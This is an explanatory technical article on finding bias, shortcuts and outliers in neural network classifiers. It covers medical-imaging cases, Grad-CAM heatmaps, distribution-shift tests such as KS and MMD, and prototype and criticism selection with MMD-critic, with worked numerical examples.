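# Concept-based and example-based explanations for finding bias and outliers in neural networks

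## Faults in data and models, and what a heatmap can show

Concept-based and example-based explanations are two ways to find out what a neural network has learned and what its training data contain. A concept-based explanation relates the network's behaviour to a concept, a property that people can name, such as stripes, a ruler in the picture or a patient's sex. An example-based explanation consists of typical items from the data, unusual ones, or those that most influenced a prediction. People who audit networks use both to look for bias and outliers, which are examples that lie far from the rest of the dataset, alone or in a small cluster. The more familiar tool for this is the saliency map, a heatmap that marks the parts of an input that matter most to a prediction.

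Most of the networks in this field are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a radiograph, and returns a score for each of several classes. It computes the scores through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for an input is called its activation, or its representation of that input. Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce its average error on labelled examples. Training and many explanation methods depend on gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one of the numbers it depends on changes slightly. If raising one number in an activation by 0.01 raises the score for "arthritis" by 0.02, the gradient is 2.

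### A network that relies on a hospital tag

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who has to judge a network that detects arthritis in knee radiographs. She does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the image. Suppose the network grades the severity of the disease, and the tag comes from a specialist clinic where most patients have severe arthritis. The tag then predicts the grade in the training data and in any test data from the same hospitals, so the network can score well while making little use of the knee.

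The link between tag and grade is a spurious correlation because it holds in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. It becomes a shortcut once a trained model uses it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, traces such correlations to two origins, distorted samples and the world itself. The hospital tag correlation comes from a distorted sample, and better data collection would remove it. But ducks appear on water more often than woodpeckers do, and careful sampling won't change that. Whether the water counts as spurious depends on the task, since someone classifying habitats would need it. Models learn shortcuts because training rewards a low average error and the labels don't specify which features should produce it. Training tends to favour the spurious feature when it is simpler or less noisy than the relevant one.

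Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report a real case similar to the tag example in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 and 0.733 when each hospital was tested separately, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. One clue to the hospital was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image.

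Hip fracture detection shows a similar problem without a visible tag. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained a network that detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. A model for identifying the scanner from the same kind of image reached 1.00. To measure how much the fracture score depended on such side information, they built test sets in which patients with and without fractures were increasingly similar. Matching on age and sex left the AUC at 0.76. Adding body mass index, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67, and adding hospital variables such as the scanner and the priority of the order lowered it to 0.52, no better than guessing. Another group's network stayed at 0.99 when tested the same way, though fewer variables were available for matching.

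The third case is a skin-cancer network approved in Europe as a medical device. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested it on 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each photographed before and after the skin was drawn on with a violet surgical marker. Specificity, the share of benign moles that the network recognised as benign, fell from 84.1% to 45.8% with the ink, and rose to 97.2% when the ink was cropped out. The likely cause is that doctors mark suspicious lesions, so ink was common among the melanomas in the training data. A heatmap did point to the ink in this case, which is evidence to weigh against the criticism of heatmaps below.

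### Other faults in the data

A shortcut can arise even when every image and label is correct, because it comes from how often two things occur together in the data. An under-represented group is a closely related fault. If hardly any severe cases in the radiograph example lack the tag, the network has had few chances to learn what severe arthritis looks like without one. A group can also be rare without any shortcut, as patients with a metal knee implant might be.

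A wrong label affects a single example, such as a healthy knee labelled as severe. Such errors are common in routine data. When Zech and colleagues checked by hand, they found inconsistent labels even for whether a radiograph showed the chest from the front or the side. An isolated outlier, such as one elbow among thousands of knees, may have the right label. It also need not be a mistake, since a rare disease looks unlike ordinary cases too, and the network should see such examples.

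Foreign examples are harder to notice when they form a cluster, because each has close neighbours. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* reports that most of the published COVID-19 classifiers it discusses took their images without the disease from a collection of children aged one to five. If the images with COVID-19 showed adults, a network could score well by telling children from adults. Zech and colleagues found a subtler cluster at Mount Sinai, where the emergency department's scanners stored radiographs with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. They noticed this only after looking through images by hand. Exact copies form the tightest clusters. The skin-lesion collection in *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* contains 425 of them because of a clerical error. An image with copies in both the training and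 the test data makes the test too easy.

The last fault is a shift, a difference between the training data and the data the network receives in use, such as data from a new scanner or a new group of patients. Auditors can face a similar difference, because the data on which they examine a trained model, called the audit set, may not be its training data. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) count working without the original training set as an advantage of concept methods. However, a correlation found in the audit set may then have been absent from the training data.

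### Benchmarks and worst-group accuracy

To test whether a method finds such faults, researchers need data whose faults they already know. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built one such dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. They also used CelebA, an image dataset of celebrity faces. The label is hair colour, the spurious attribute is gender, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

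Label and attribute together divide each dataset into four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g}\ \frac{\text{correctly classified test images in group } g}{\text{all test images in group } g}$$

An ordinary network reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on its worst group; on CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The average hides this failure because rare groups count for little in it. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training data, so misclassifying every waterbird on land would lower the average by only about 1.2 percentage points. Measuring worst-group accuracy, however, requires someone to have named the spurious attribute and labelled the images for it, which an auditor facing an unknown fault has not done. Waterbirds also contains labelling errors,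 and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a version with corrected labels.

The benchmark closest to practice comes from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose archive holds close-up photographs of skin lesions. The 2019 edition has 25,331 images. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) found dark, rounded borders in 9,187 of them, rulers in 3,445 and ink in 621. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes another selection from the archive, in which coloured patches stuck to the skin appear in 8,349 of 17,881 benign images and in none of the 2,513 malignant ones. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) showed that a network trained on such data uses the patches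 as a sign that a lesion is benign.

Ordinary test data cannot expose this shortcut because its malignant lesions never appear with a patch, so the shortcut never causes a missed cancer. Researchers have to create the missing cases by pasting patches onto malignant images. When *S²COPE* (2026) did this, a classifier built on a frozen vision-language model misclassified 74.9% of the malignant images it had previously classified correctly.

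### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, is a saliency method for convolutional networks. Their layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the maps of the last convolutional layer, which respond to parts of objects and still show where those parts are.

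The computation starts by running the image through the network. This gives the feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ and the score $y^c$ for a chosen class $c$, taken before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The next step is to compute the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every map. Averaging the gradients over the $Z$ cells of map $k$ gives the map a single weight:

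$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive weight means that more of this pattern would, on average, raise the score for the class. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps, with every negative value set to zero by a function known as ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the older networks VGG and AlexNet, and interpolation stretches it to the size of the image.

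An invented case with two maps of four cells shows what the last step does. Let the first map respond to a narrowed joint at the upper left, with weight 2 for the class "arthritis", and the second to healthy bone at the lower right, with weight −1:

$$2\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-3\end{pmatrix}\ \xrightarrow{\ \mathrm{ReLU}\ }\ \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

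The heatmap has one bright cell, over the narrowed joint. ReLU has removed the evidence against arthritis, although it was stronger than the evidence for it. If the score were the sum of the four cells before ReLU, it would be −1. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they want the regions that support the class, and their maps located objects less well without ReLU. They also offer a variant that reverses the sign of the gradients. Here it would give weights of −2 and 1 and highlight only the lower right cell.

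The choice of class therefore matters in an audit. A coloured patch that lowers the score for "malignant" can be missing from the map for "malignant", and the auditor then has to compute the map for "benign" to see it. Adebayo and colleagues also advise computing the map for the class associated with the suspected signal, but an auditor can only do this if they already suspect one.

### What the heatmap leaves out

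Grad-CAM heatmaps exposed bias in a network that Selvaraju and colleagues had trained on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses. The maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

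Even in this successful case, the heatmap marked only a location. The researchers inferred that the face stood for gender, rather than age or a surgical cap, and then checked this by counting. Tong and Kagal (2020) repeated the doctor and nurse task in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, and note that a highlighted region may not coincide with a concept such as hair or a shirt. In the radiograph example, a bright corner could mean the letters on the tag, its metal, or the dark margin around it.

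Each map also covers a single image, so to draw conclusions about the model, someone has to read many maps and decide case by case what counts as suspicious. Tong and Kagal listed features to look for and examined 50 maps for every subgroup and every model, but they found suspicious maps for the balanced model as well. Because a Grad-CAM map describes only its input, it contains no information about the training examples behind the prediction, including whether they were mislabelled.

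Some faults have no single location for a heatmap to mark. A blur can cover the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues also planted a blur confined to the background, for which a heatmap could at best highlight everything around the object. The signs of a radiograph's origin are similarly spread out. Zech and colleagues divided chest images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The metal token stood out on their heatmaps only after they had subtracted the average over all regions.

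Heatmaps therefore cannot answer all the questions of the engineer with the knee radiographs. She needs to know whether the images from a new hospital differ as a set from the training images, and how. She also needs to know which radiographs are typical of the data and which resemble none of the typical ones, which training examples pushed the network towards a particular wrong grade, and whether those examples were labelled correctly. If she suspects the tag, she needs to know whether the network uses it or its representation merely contains it. If she suspects nothing, she needs a way to discover the tag and then find every image it affects.

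## Testing whether two sets of data differ

The engineer can use a distribution test to check whether the radiographs from a new hospital differ as a set from the training images. The test measures the difference between two samples and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes such tests, which evaluate a whole batch of images, from outlier scores, which are calculated for each image separately. If the new hospital sends only radiographs of women, every image may look ordinary even though the batch differs from a training set that includes both men and women.

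The auditor first chooses two samples to compare, which can be training data and data collected in deployment, data from two hospitals, or data from two groups of patients. To represent the training data, it is better to use images that come from the same source but were not used in training, as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) did in *Failing Loudly*. Networks are often more confident on images they have trained on, and that alone could produce a difference between the samples.

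The auditor next reduces each image to a short representation, such as the network's class probabilities or an activation from an inner layer, because tests on thousands of raw pixels tend to miss differences. A test then turns the two sets of representations into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. The auditor rejects that assumption when the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, usually 0.05. Running several tests requires a stricter level. After a rejection, the auditor looks at the examples that led to it.

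### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each class output

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two lists of single numbers, such as the probabilities of "severe arthritis" that the network gave to the images in each sample. Let $F_p(z)$ and $F_q(z)$ be the shares of the two lists that lie at or below a value $z$. The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

$$Z=\sup_z\,|F_p(z)-F_q(z)|$$

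If 60% of the reference images and 35% of the new ones have a probability of 0.3 or less, the gap at that point is 0.25. The same gap gives a smaller p-value when the samples are larger.

A network with ten classes produces ten such lists, so the auditor runs ten tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 level would be $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005. The auditor concludes that the two sets differ only if the smallest of the ten p-values is below 0.005. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less even when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because the ten probabilities add up to 1. The correction also makes real differences easier to miss.

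Testing each number separately can also miss changes in how the numbers relate to each other. Suppose half of the radiographs in both the old and the new data carry a hospital tag, and half show severe arthritis. In the old data the tag and the disease always occur together, and in the new data they are unrelated. Separate tests on the tag and the disease will find nothing, although the link between them is what creates a shortcut. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, measured this weakness on five families of artificial data in which the relation between features and label changed. Separate KS tests missed the change entirely in two families, while tests that compared features and label jointly detected it in all five.

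### Maximum mean discrepancy, worked by hand

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is one such joint test. It relies on a kernel, a function that returns the similarity of two inputs. The kernel in this example is $k(x,y)=\exp(-(x-y)^2/2)$, which is 1 for identical numbers and approaches 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them:

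$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

In the sample {0, 1}, each number has similarity 1 to itself and 0.607 to the other, so the average similarity is (1 + 1 + 0.607 + 0.607)/4 = 0.803. The sample {2, 3} has the same average. Between the samples, the four similarities are 0.135 (0 and 2), 0.011 (0 and 3), 0.607 (1 and 2) and 0.135 (1 and 3), with an average of 0.222. The squared MMD is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.222 ≈ 1.16. Statisticians call this version biased because it includes each number's similarity to itself, which raises the result. Leaving those terms out gives 0.77.

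To judge whether 1.16 is large, a permutation test pools the four numbers and deals them out again in every possible way. If both samples came from the same distribution, every way of dealing them would be equally likely. There are six ways to choose which two numbers form the first sample, but swapping the two samples changes nothing, so only three values occur:

| Split | Squared MMD (biased) |
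|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 1.16 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | 0.57 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0.22 |

The observed split has the largest value, and two of the six arrangements reach it, so the p-value is 2/6 = 1/3. Two samples of two numbers each can't give a smaller p-value, even if they are {0, 1} and {1000, 1001}. The minimum is 2/20 = 0.1 with three numbers per sample and 2/70 ≈ 0.03 with four, which is the first to fall below 0.05. For large samples, software draws a few hundred random rearrangements instead of listing them all.

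Statistical power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when the distributions differ. At the 0.05 level, the test on four numbers has a power of zero. *Two-sample Testing Using Deep Learning* (Kirchler, Khorasani and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard terms "type-1 error" for a false alarm and "type-2 error" for a missed difference. The chosen level limits only the probability of a type-1 error, so a test that does not reject the null hypothesis has not shown that the samples are alike.

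Power also depends on the kernel. If the kernel were so narrow that each number resembled only itself, all three splits above would have a squared MMD of 1, and the test could never reject, whatever the sample size. Researchers often set the kernel's width from the median distance between the pooled points. MMD is also used outside testing, for example to choose prototypes.

### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

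The classifier two-sample test needs no kernel. The auditor splits both samples in half, trains a new classifier, often called a domain classifier, on the first halves to predict which sample an image came from, and tests it on the remaining images. If the samples share a distribution, the classifier can do no better than chance on average, so a binomial test checks whether its accuracy is significantly above chance. With 100 held-out images, 50 from each sample, it must classify at least 59 correctly for the result to be significant at the 0.05 level.

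This test can pick up differences that nobody thought to measure. Badgeley and colleagues' scanner model shows how well a network can recognise where an image came from. But training uses half of the data, which lowers the test's power, and Kirchler and colleagues note that the result depends on how the data happen to be split. The auditor also has to train a new classifier for every comparison.

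### The benchmark in *Failing Loudly*

Rabanser and colleagues compared these tests on two image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They altered the test images by adding noise, by rotating, shifting and zooming, by making tiny changes designed to fool the network (adversarial changes), or by removing images of one class. They varied the strength of the alterations and usually applied them to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. Each detector compared unaltered images with between 10 and 10,000 altered ones at the 0.05 significance level, over five random splits of the data. They limited the kernel tests to 1,000 images because the computation required grows with the square of the sample size.

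The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each of some of the detectors caught. The autoencoder is a network with random weights that compresses an image to 32 numbers.

| Representation and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
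| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Domain classifier, binomial test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the class probabilities did best overall, which was convenient because any trained classifier already produces these probabilities. Unexpectedly, many separate tests with a Bonferroni correction performed about as well as MMD.

Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the shift. With 100 test images, the KS tests on class probabilities detected 70% of the strong rotations, shifts and zooms, but only 7% of the cases where images of one class were missing. With 10,000 test images, the rate for missing images rose only to 70%, and weak noise was still detected only 10% of the time. Detection also depended on the share of altered images. With 100 test images, the rate was 64% when all of them had changed and 25% when a tenth had. Rabanser and colleagues suggest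 outlier detection for the latter case. A distribution test is therefore poorly suited to finding a small group of foreign radiographs in a large dataset.

When Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark, their detection rates for three of the methods differed from the originals by only 3 to 5 percentage points on average.

### Class outputs or inner layers

Class probabilities can lose traces of a scanner or patient group that barely affect the prediction. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) kept the KS tests but replaced class probabilities with a representation taken from an inner layer. It recorded how strongly each image activated the connections in that layer, then measured how far this pattern lay from the average pattern of each class in the training data. Over several datasets and kinds of image distortion, this raised average power from 24.7% to 40.7% with 100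 images and from 59.2% to 80.4% with 1,000. On MNIST, the tests detected the strongest blur in 92% of trials with the new representation, compared with 5% with class probabilities. The new representation brought no improvement when only the class proportions changed.

Medical images show the same division. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested chest radiographs, mammograms and retinal photographs. KS tests on the outputs were best at detecting a change in prevalence, the share of patients with the disease. But they detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of women among the chest radiographs. They detected 25% of scanner changes with 250 mammography exams, while MMD on the features of any trained image encoder detected at least 80%. Encoders trained without labels were best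 suited, since training an encoder to find pneumonia does little to make it keep other details.

Tests on inner-layer features do not always detect shifts better than tests on a network's outputs. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, compared detectors on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, using noise, rotation, zoom, adversarial changes and unusual images as shifts. They used the AUC to measure how well each detector separated shifted batches from unshifted ones. For batches of 1,000 images and a ResNet50 network, KS tests reached an AUC of 1.00 on class probabilities and 0.86 on inner-layer features. Many of these shifts directly disturb the prediction, which favours tests on the outputs, but an auditor looking for a tag or a scanner cannot assume that it will disturb the prediction too.

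Roschewitz and colleagues therefore run both tests and apply the Bonferroni correction to all the p-values together. If they find a shift, they estimate the new prevalence from the network's outputs, resample the reference images to match it, and test again. If the difference disappears, it was due to prevalence, but if it remains, the images themselves have changed. In the arthritis example, this would help distinguish a hospital with sicker patients from one with a different scanner.

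### Improvements in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to make MMD more powerful and less dependent on the choice of a single kernel. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) notes that MMD's power depends strongly on the kernel and the representation. Several methods it reviews choose the kernel using one part of the data and run the test on the rest, so that the choice doesn't cause false alarms. *DUAL* (2025) combines several kernels in a single test, some on the original features and some on learned ones. Its power stayed relatively high and stable even with randomly initialised kernels.

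A common form of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test assumes that both samples are the same size, but auditors often have thousands of reference images and only a few hundred new ones. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) adapts MMD to unequal samples and shows that using all the available data increases the test's power.

MMD also takes less computation than it used to. Pullu and colleagues approximated the kernel with random features, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of rows instead of its square. They ran this version on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, after artificially changing the relation between the features and a constructed label. With the stronger changes, it detected 80.4% of the affected stretches of data and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the others. It became unreliable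 when the change flipped 0.57% of the labels or fewer.

### From a rejection to an explanation

A p-value does not identify what has changed, but one way to find out is to look at the images that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new sample. Rabanser and colleagues found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which were supposed to be alike. Many of the most distinctive images showed the digit 6, so they compared the sixes in the two sets pixel by pixel. The smallest p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, below the Bonferroni threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels. The training sixes leaned slightly to the right, and the test sixes were more open and centred.

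Javanbakhat, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging*, obtain such a list without a domain classifier. They compute the average activation of each sample, $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$, and use the squared distance between them as the statistic:

$$S=\frac{nm}{n+m}\,\lVert\mu_X-\mu_Y\rVert^2$$

An example's score is the amount by which removing it lowers $S$. With the numbers from the MMD example as one-dimensional activations, the means are 0.5 and 2.5 and $S$ is 4. Removing 0 lowers $S$ to 1.5, so its score is 2.5. Removing 1 raises $S$ to about 4.17, so its score is about −0.17. This means 0 is distinctive of its sample, while 1 makes the two samples look more alike.

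Rabanser and colleagues had tried a similar removal idea with unremarkable results, but it worked here. In a comparison of 200 healthy and 200 diseased retinas, scores tended to rise with disease severity, and mild cases often had negative scores because they resembled healthy eyes. Some images had scores that did not fit their group, which could indicate an unusual case, poor image quality or a wrong label. The team also produced heatmaps by applying Grad-CAM to $S$ instead of a class score. For two groups of brain scans that differed in hippocampus volume, the heatmaps highlighted that region.

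Testing each concept separately identifies differences by name instead of by location. The auditor lists concepts such as the tag, the patient's sex and the brightness of the image, records them for every image, and runs a test on each. A KS test suits a measurement such as brightness, and a chi-squared test, which compares counts, suits a yes-or-no concept. Suppose the tag appears in 60 of 200 reference images and 20 of 200 new ones. The chi-squared statistic is then 25, with a p-value below 0.000001, which is still significant if the auditor tested ten concepts at a threshold of 0.005. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) lists tests on single features as a common way to find the source of a shift. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) combines tests for an overall shift with tests for shifts in particular variables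 to explain a drop in performance.

This approach can find only concepts that someone has listed and recorded. Comparing images with the same diagnosis helps, because otherwise a difference in the tag may arise only because one hospital treats more severe cases.

### How a test can mislead

With enough data, a trivial difference becomes significant. The domain classifier that needed 59 correct answers out of 100 for significance needs only 5,083 out of 10,000, or 50.8%. The slanted sixes in MNIST are a real example, and that shift was harmless according to the check for harm in *Failing Loudly*. For this check, people label a few of the images that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, and the auditor measures the network's accuracy on them. Rabanser and colleagues also split photographs of 100 objects by viewing angle. The tests detected the difference, but the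 network's accuracy did not fall.

Parts of the Trendyol table differed in ways unrelated to the planted change. Separate KS tests flagged every stretch of the data as different, changed or not, because some columns behaved like identification numbers, whose values differ between any two parts of a table. The usual form of MMD also flagged 98.4% of the unchanged stretches. The faster version avoided this partly because Pullu and colleagues set its threshold using stretches without the planted change. Some of those stretches were also used to measure its false-alarm rate, so the true rate may be slightly higher than 3.2%.

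The test in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) rejects only if the distance between the two distributions exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The auditor can take $\varepsilon$ from a pair of datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable. If there is no such pair, Zhou and colleagues suggest adding noise to one dataset and using the largest amount that still seems negligible. They also rescale MMD, because pairs of distributions with the same MMD can differ in how easily a test tells them apart. They calculate the rejection threshold from a normal approximation, because an ordinary permutation test shuffles images between the datasets, which assumes that the distributions are identical. The choice of $\varepsilon$ is the method's weak point, since a tolerance based on overall distance could still miss a small tag that strongly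 affects the network's output.

Tests on small samples can miss real differences. If 2% of a hospital's radiographs have inverted colours, a random sample of 50 contains none of them 36% of the time, and no test can then detect them. For samples of fewer than 100, *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) favours Detectron, a method for detecting harmful shifts. Detectron trains further classifiers to agree with the original classifier on data like the training set and to disagree with it on the new data. If they do disagree on the new data, the training data did not determine how to classify the new images.

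Treating images as independent can also overstate the amount of evidence. Four mammograms from one exam resemble one another, so shuffling them separately would produce too many false alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore kept the images from each exam together when they drew samples and ran permutation tests.

Even a large, real difference in the data does not show that the network uses it. MMD on a general image encoder does not involve the audited network, so it would detect a new hospital tag whether or not that network had learned to rely on tags. Tests on the network's own outputs give more direct evidence of what it uses, but those outputs also change when the new patients are sicker. The two samples can also match perfectly while the network relies on the tag, if the tag accompanies severe arthritis in both the training images and the new ones.

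## Finding typical and atypical examples with prototypes

A distribution test reduces thousands of radiographs to a single p-value. To learn what the images contain, the engineer has to look at some of them. Prototypes and criticisms help her choose which ones, without a second dataset or a list of suspected concepts. A prototype is an example, or an average of examples, that represents many others. A criticism is an example that the chosen prototypes represent badly. By looking at twenty prototypes of severe arthritis, she may find that nearly every typical case has a hospital tag. The criticisms may include the rare severe cases without a tag, a group of images with inverted colours, or a radiograph of an elbow.

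Many methods choose only prototypes. One is k-medoids clustering, which splits the data into k clusters and returns the most central example of each, as Poché and Hervier (2023) describe in their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argued in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes alone rarely convey a complex dataset. If 96% of the eagles in a collection fly against the sky and 4% perch on branches, the typical photographs all show sky, and a reader can't tell from them that the exceptions exist. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore selects prototypes and then exceptions, which they call criticisms.

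### How MMD-critic chooses prototypes

MMD-critic looks for a small set of examples whose maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the whole dataset is as low as possible. For $n$ examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a set $S$ of $m$ prototypes, the method maximises

$$J(S)=\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)-\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}k(x_i,x_j)$$

The first term is twice the average similarity between the prototypes and the data, so it is larger when the prototypes come from crowded regions. The second term subtracts the average similarity among the prototypes, so a near-copy of an existing prototype adds little to the total.

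There are more than $10^{23}$ ways to choose ten examples out of 1,000, so MMD-critic adds one prototype at a time, always the one that gives the highest $J$. With the data {0, 1, 2, 5} and the kernel from the previous section, the number 1 has the highest average similarity to the data, 0.55, and becomes the first prototype with $J=0.11$. Adding 0 or 2 would raise $J$ to 0.19, but adding 5 raises it to 0.31. Although 5 is the least typical number, adding it raises $J$ the most because it makes up a quarter of the data and is not similar to 1.

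In a larger dataset, a rare group gets a prototype only if it makes up a large enough share of the images. Suppose images have similarity 1 within a group and 0 between groups, and the rarer of two groups has a share $p$. With $m$ prototypes, the squared MMD is $2p^2$ if none of them comes from the rare group and $2(p-1/m)^2$ if one does. The second value is lower only when $p$ exceeds $1/(2m)$. For ten prototypes this threshold is 5%, so the perched eagles, at 4%, would get none.

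Kim and colleagues proved that the greedy search reaches at least 63% of the best possible $J$, but only for certain kernels. Jitkrittum (2017) lists the conditions in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, a set of seminar slides on the paper. One limits the similarity between different examples to roughly $1/n^3$, or a billionth for 1,000 images. Such a kernel treats different images as almost completely dissimilar, so the guarantee usually won't apply to a kernel that is useful to an auditor.

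In *SPOT*, Gurumoorthy, Jawanpuria and Mishra (2021) obtained the same guarantee without these conditions by replacing MMD with optimal transport, which measures the least effort needed to move one distribution onto another. On ImageNet, their greedy method took 55 seconds, compared with 711 for MMD-critic, and its prototypes worked better for classifying other images by their nearest prototype. They also tried a shortcut that took 0.06 seconds. When one handwritten digit made up between 20% and 80% of the data, the shortcut chose mostly that digit, so a careless search can hide the groups an auditor is looking for.

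### The witness function and criticisms

To find criticisms, MMD-critic uses the witness function, which compares how crowded the data and the prototypes are around an example $x$:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k(x,x_i)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j\in S}k(x,x_j)$$

The witness function is positive at $x$ if the prototypes under-represent examples like $x$, and negative if they over-represent them. If 1 is the only prototype for {0, 1, 2, 5}, the function is −0.17 at both 0 and 2, and 0.25 at 5, so 5 is the first criticism.

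MMD-critic picks the set of criticisms that maximizes the sum of their absolute witness values plus a diversity term, the log determinant of their similarity matrix. For two criticisms, this term is log(1 − 0.81) = −1.66 if their similarity is 0.9 and −0.01 if it is 0.1. Witness values here never exceed 1 in size, so the term keeps near-copies out of the set by subtracting more than their witness values can add.

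A drawback of taking absolute values is that they discard the sign of the witness function. In the simplified eagle example with ten sky prototypes, the function is 0.04 for every perched eagle and −0.04 for every flying one, so the two groups rank equally. *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) describes a version that ranks examples by the signed value, which would put the perched eagles first.

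The witness function also gives larger values to rare groups than to isolated outliers. With a narrow kernel, an elbow among 1,000 knees has a value of only 0.001, because only its similarity to itself contributes. The diversity term can still add it to the criticisms, and a different kernel width would change the values. In practice, the criticisms also include odd single examples. Kim and colleagues found unusually written digits among theirs, as did Gurumoorthy and colleagues with a similar witness function.

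For two dog breeds from ImageNet, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. None of these is necessarily an error, and costumes may be fairly common. A person has to decide whether a criticism calls for a new label, more images of the same kind, or no change.

In the eagle example, an auditor who saw ten prototypes against the sky and several criticisms on branches would learn that sky accompanies the label. But sky helps a network recognise eagles only if it is rarer in the other classes, so the auditor has to compare the prototypes of those classes too. MMD-critic summarises each group on its own. *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification* (2018) found that MMD-critic did much worse at comparing groups of documents than methods that also favour prototypes that differ from the other groups.

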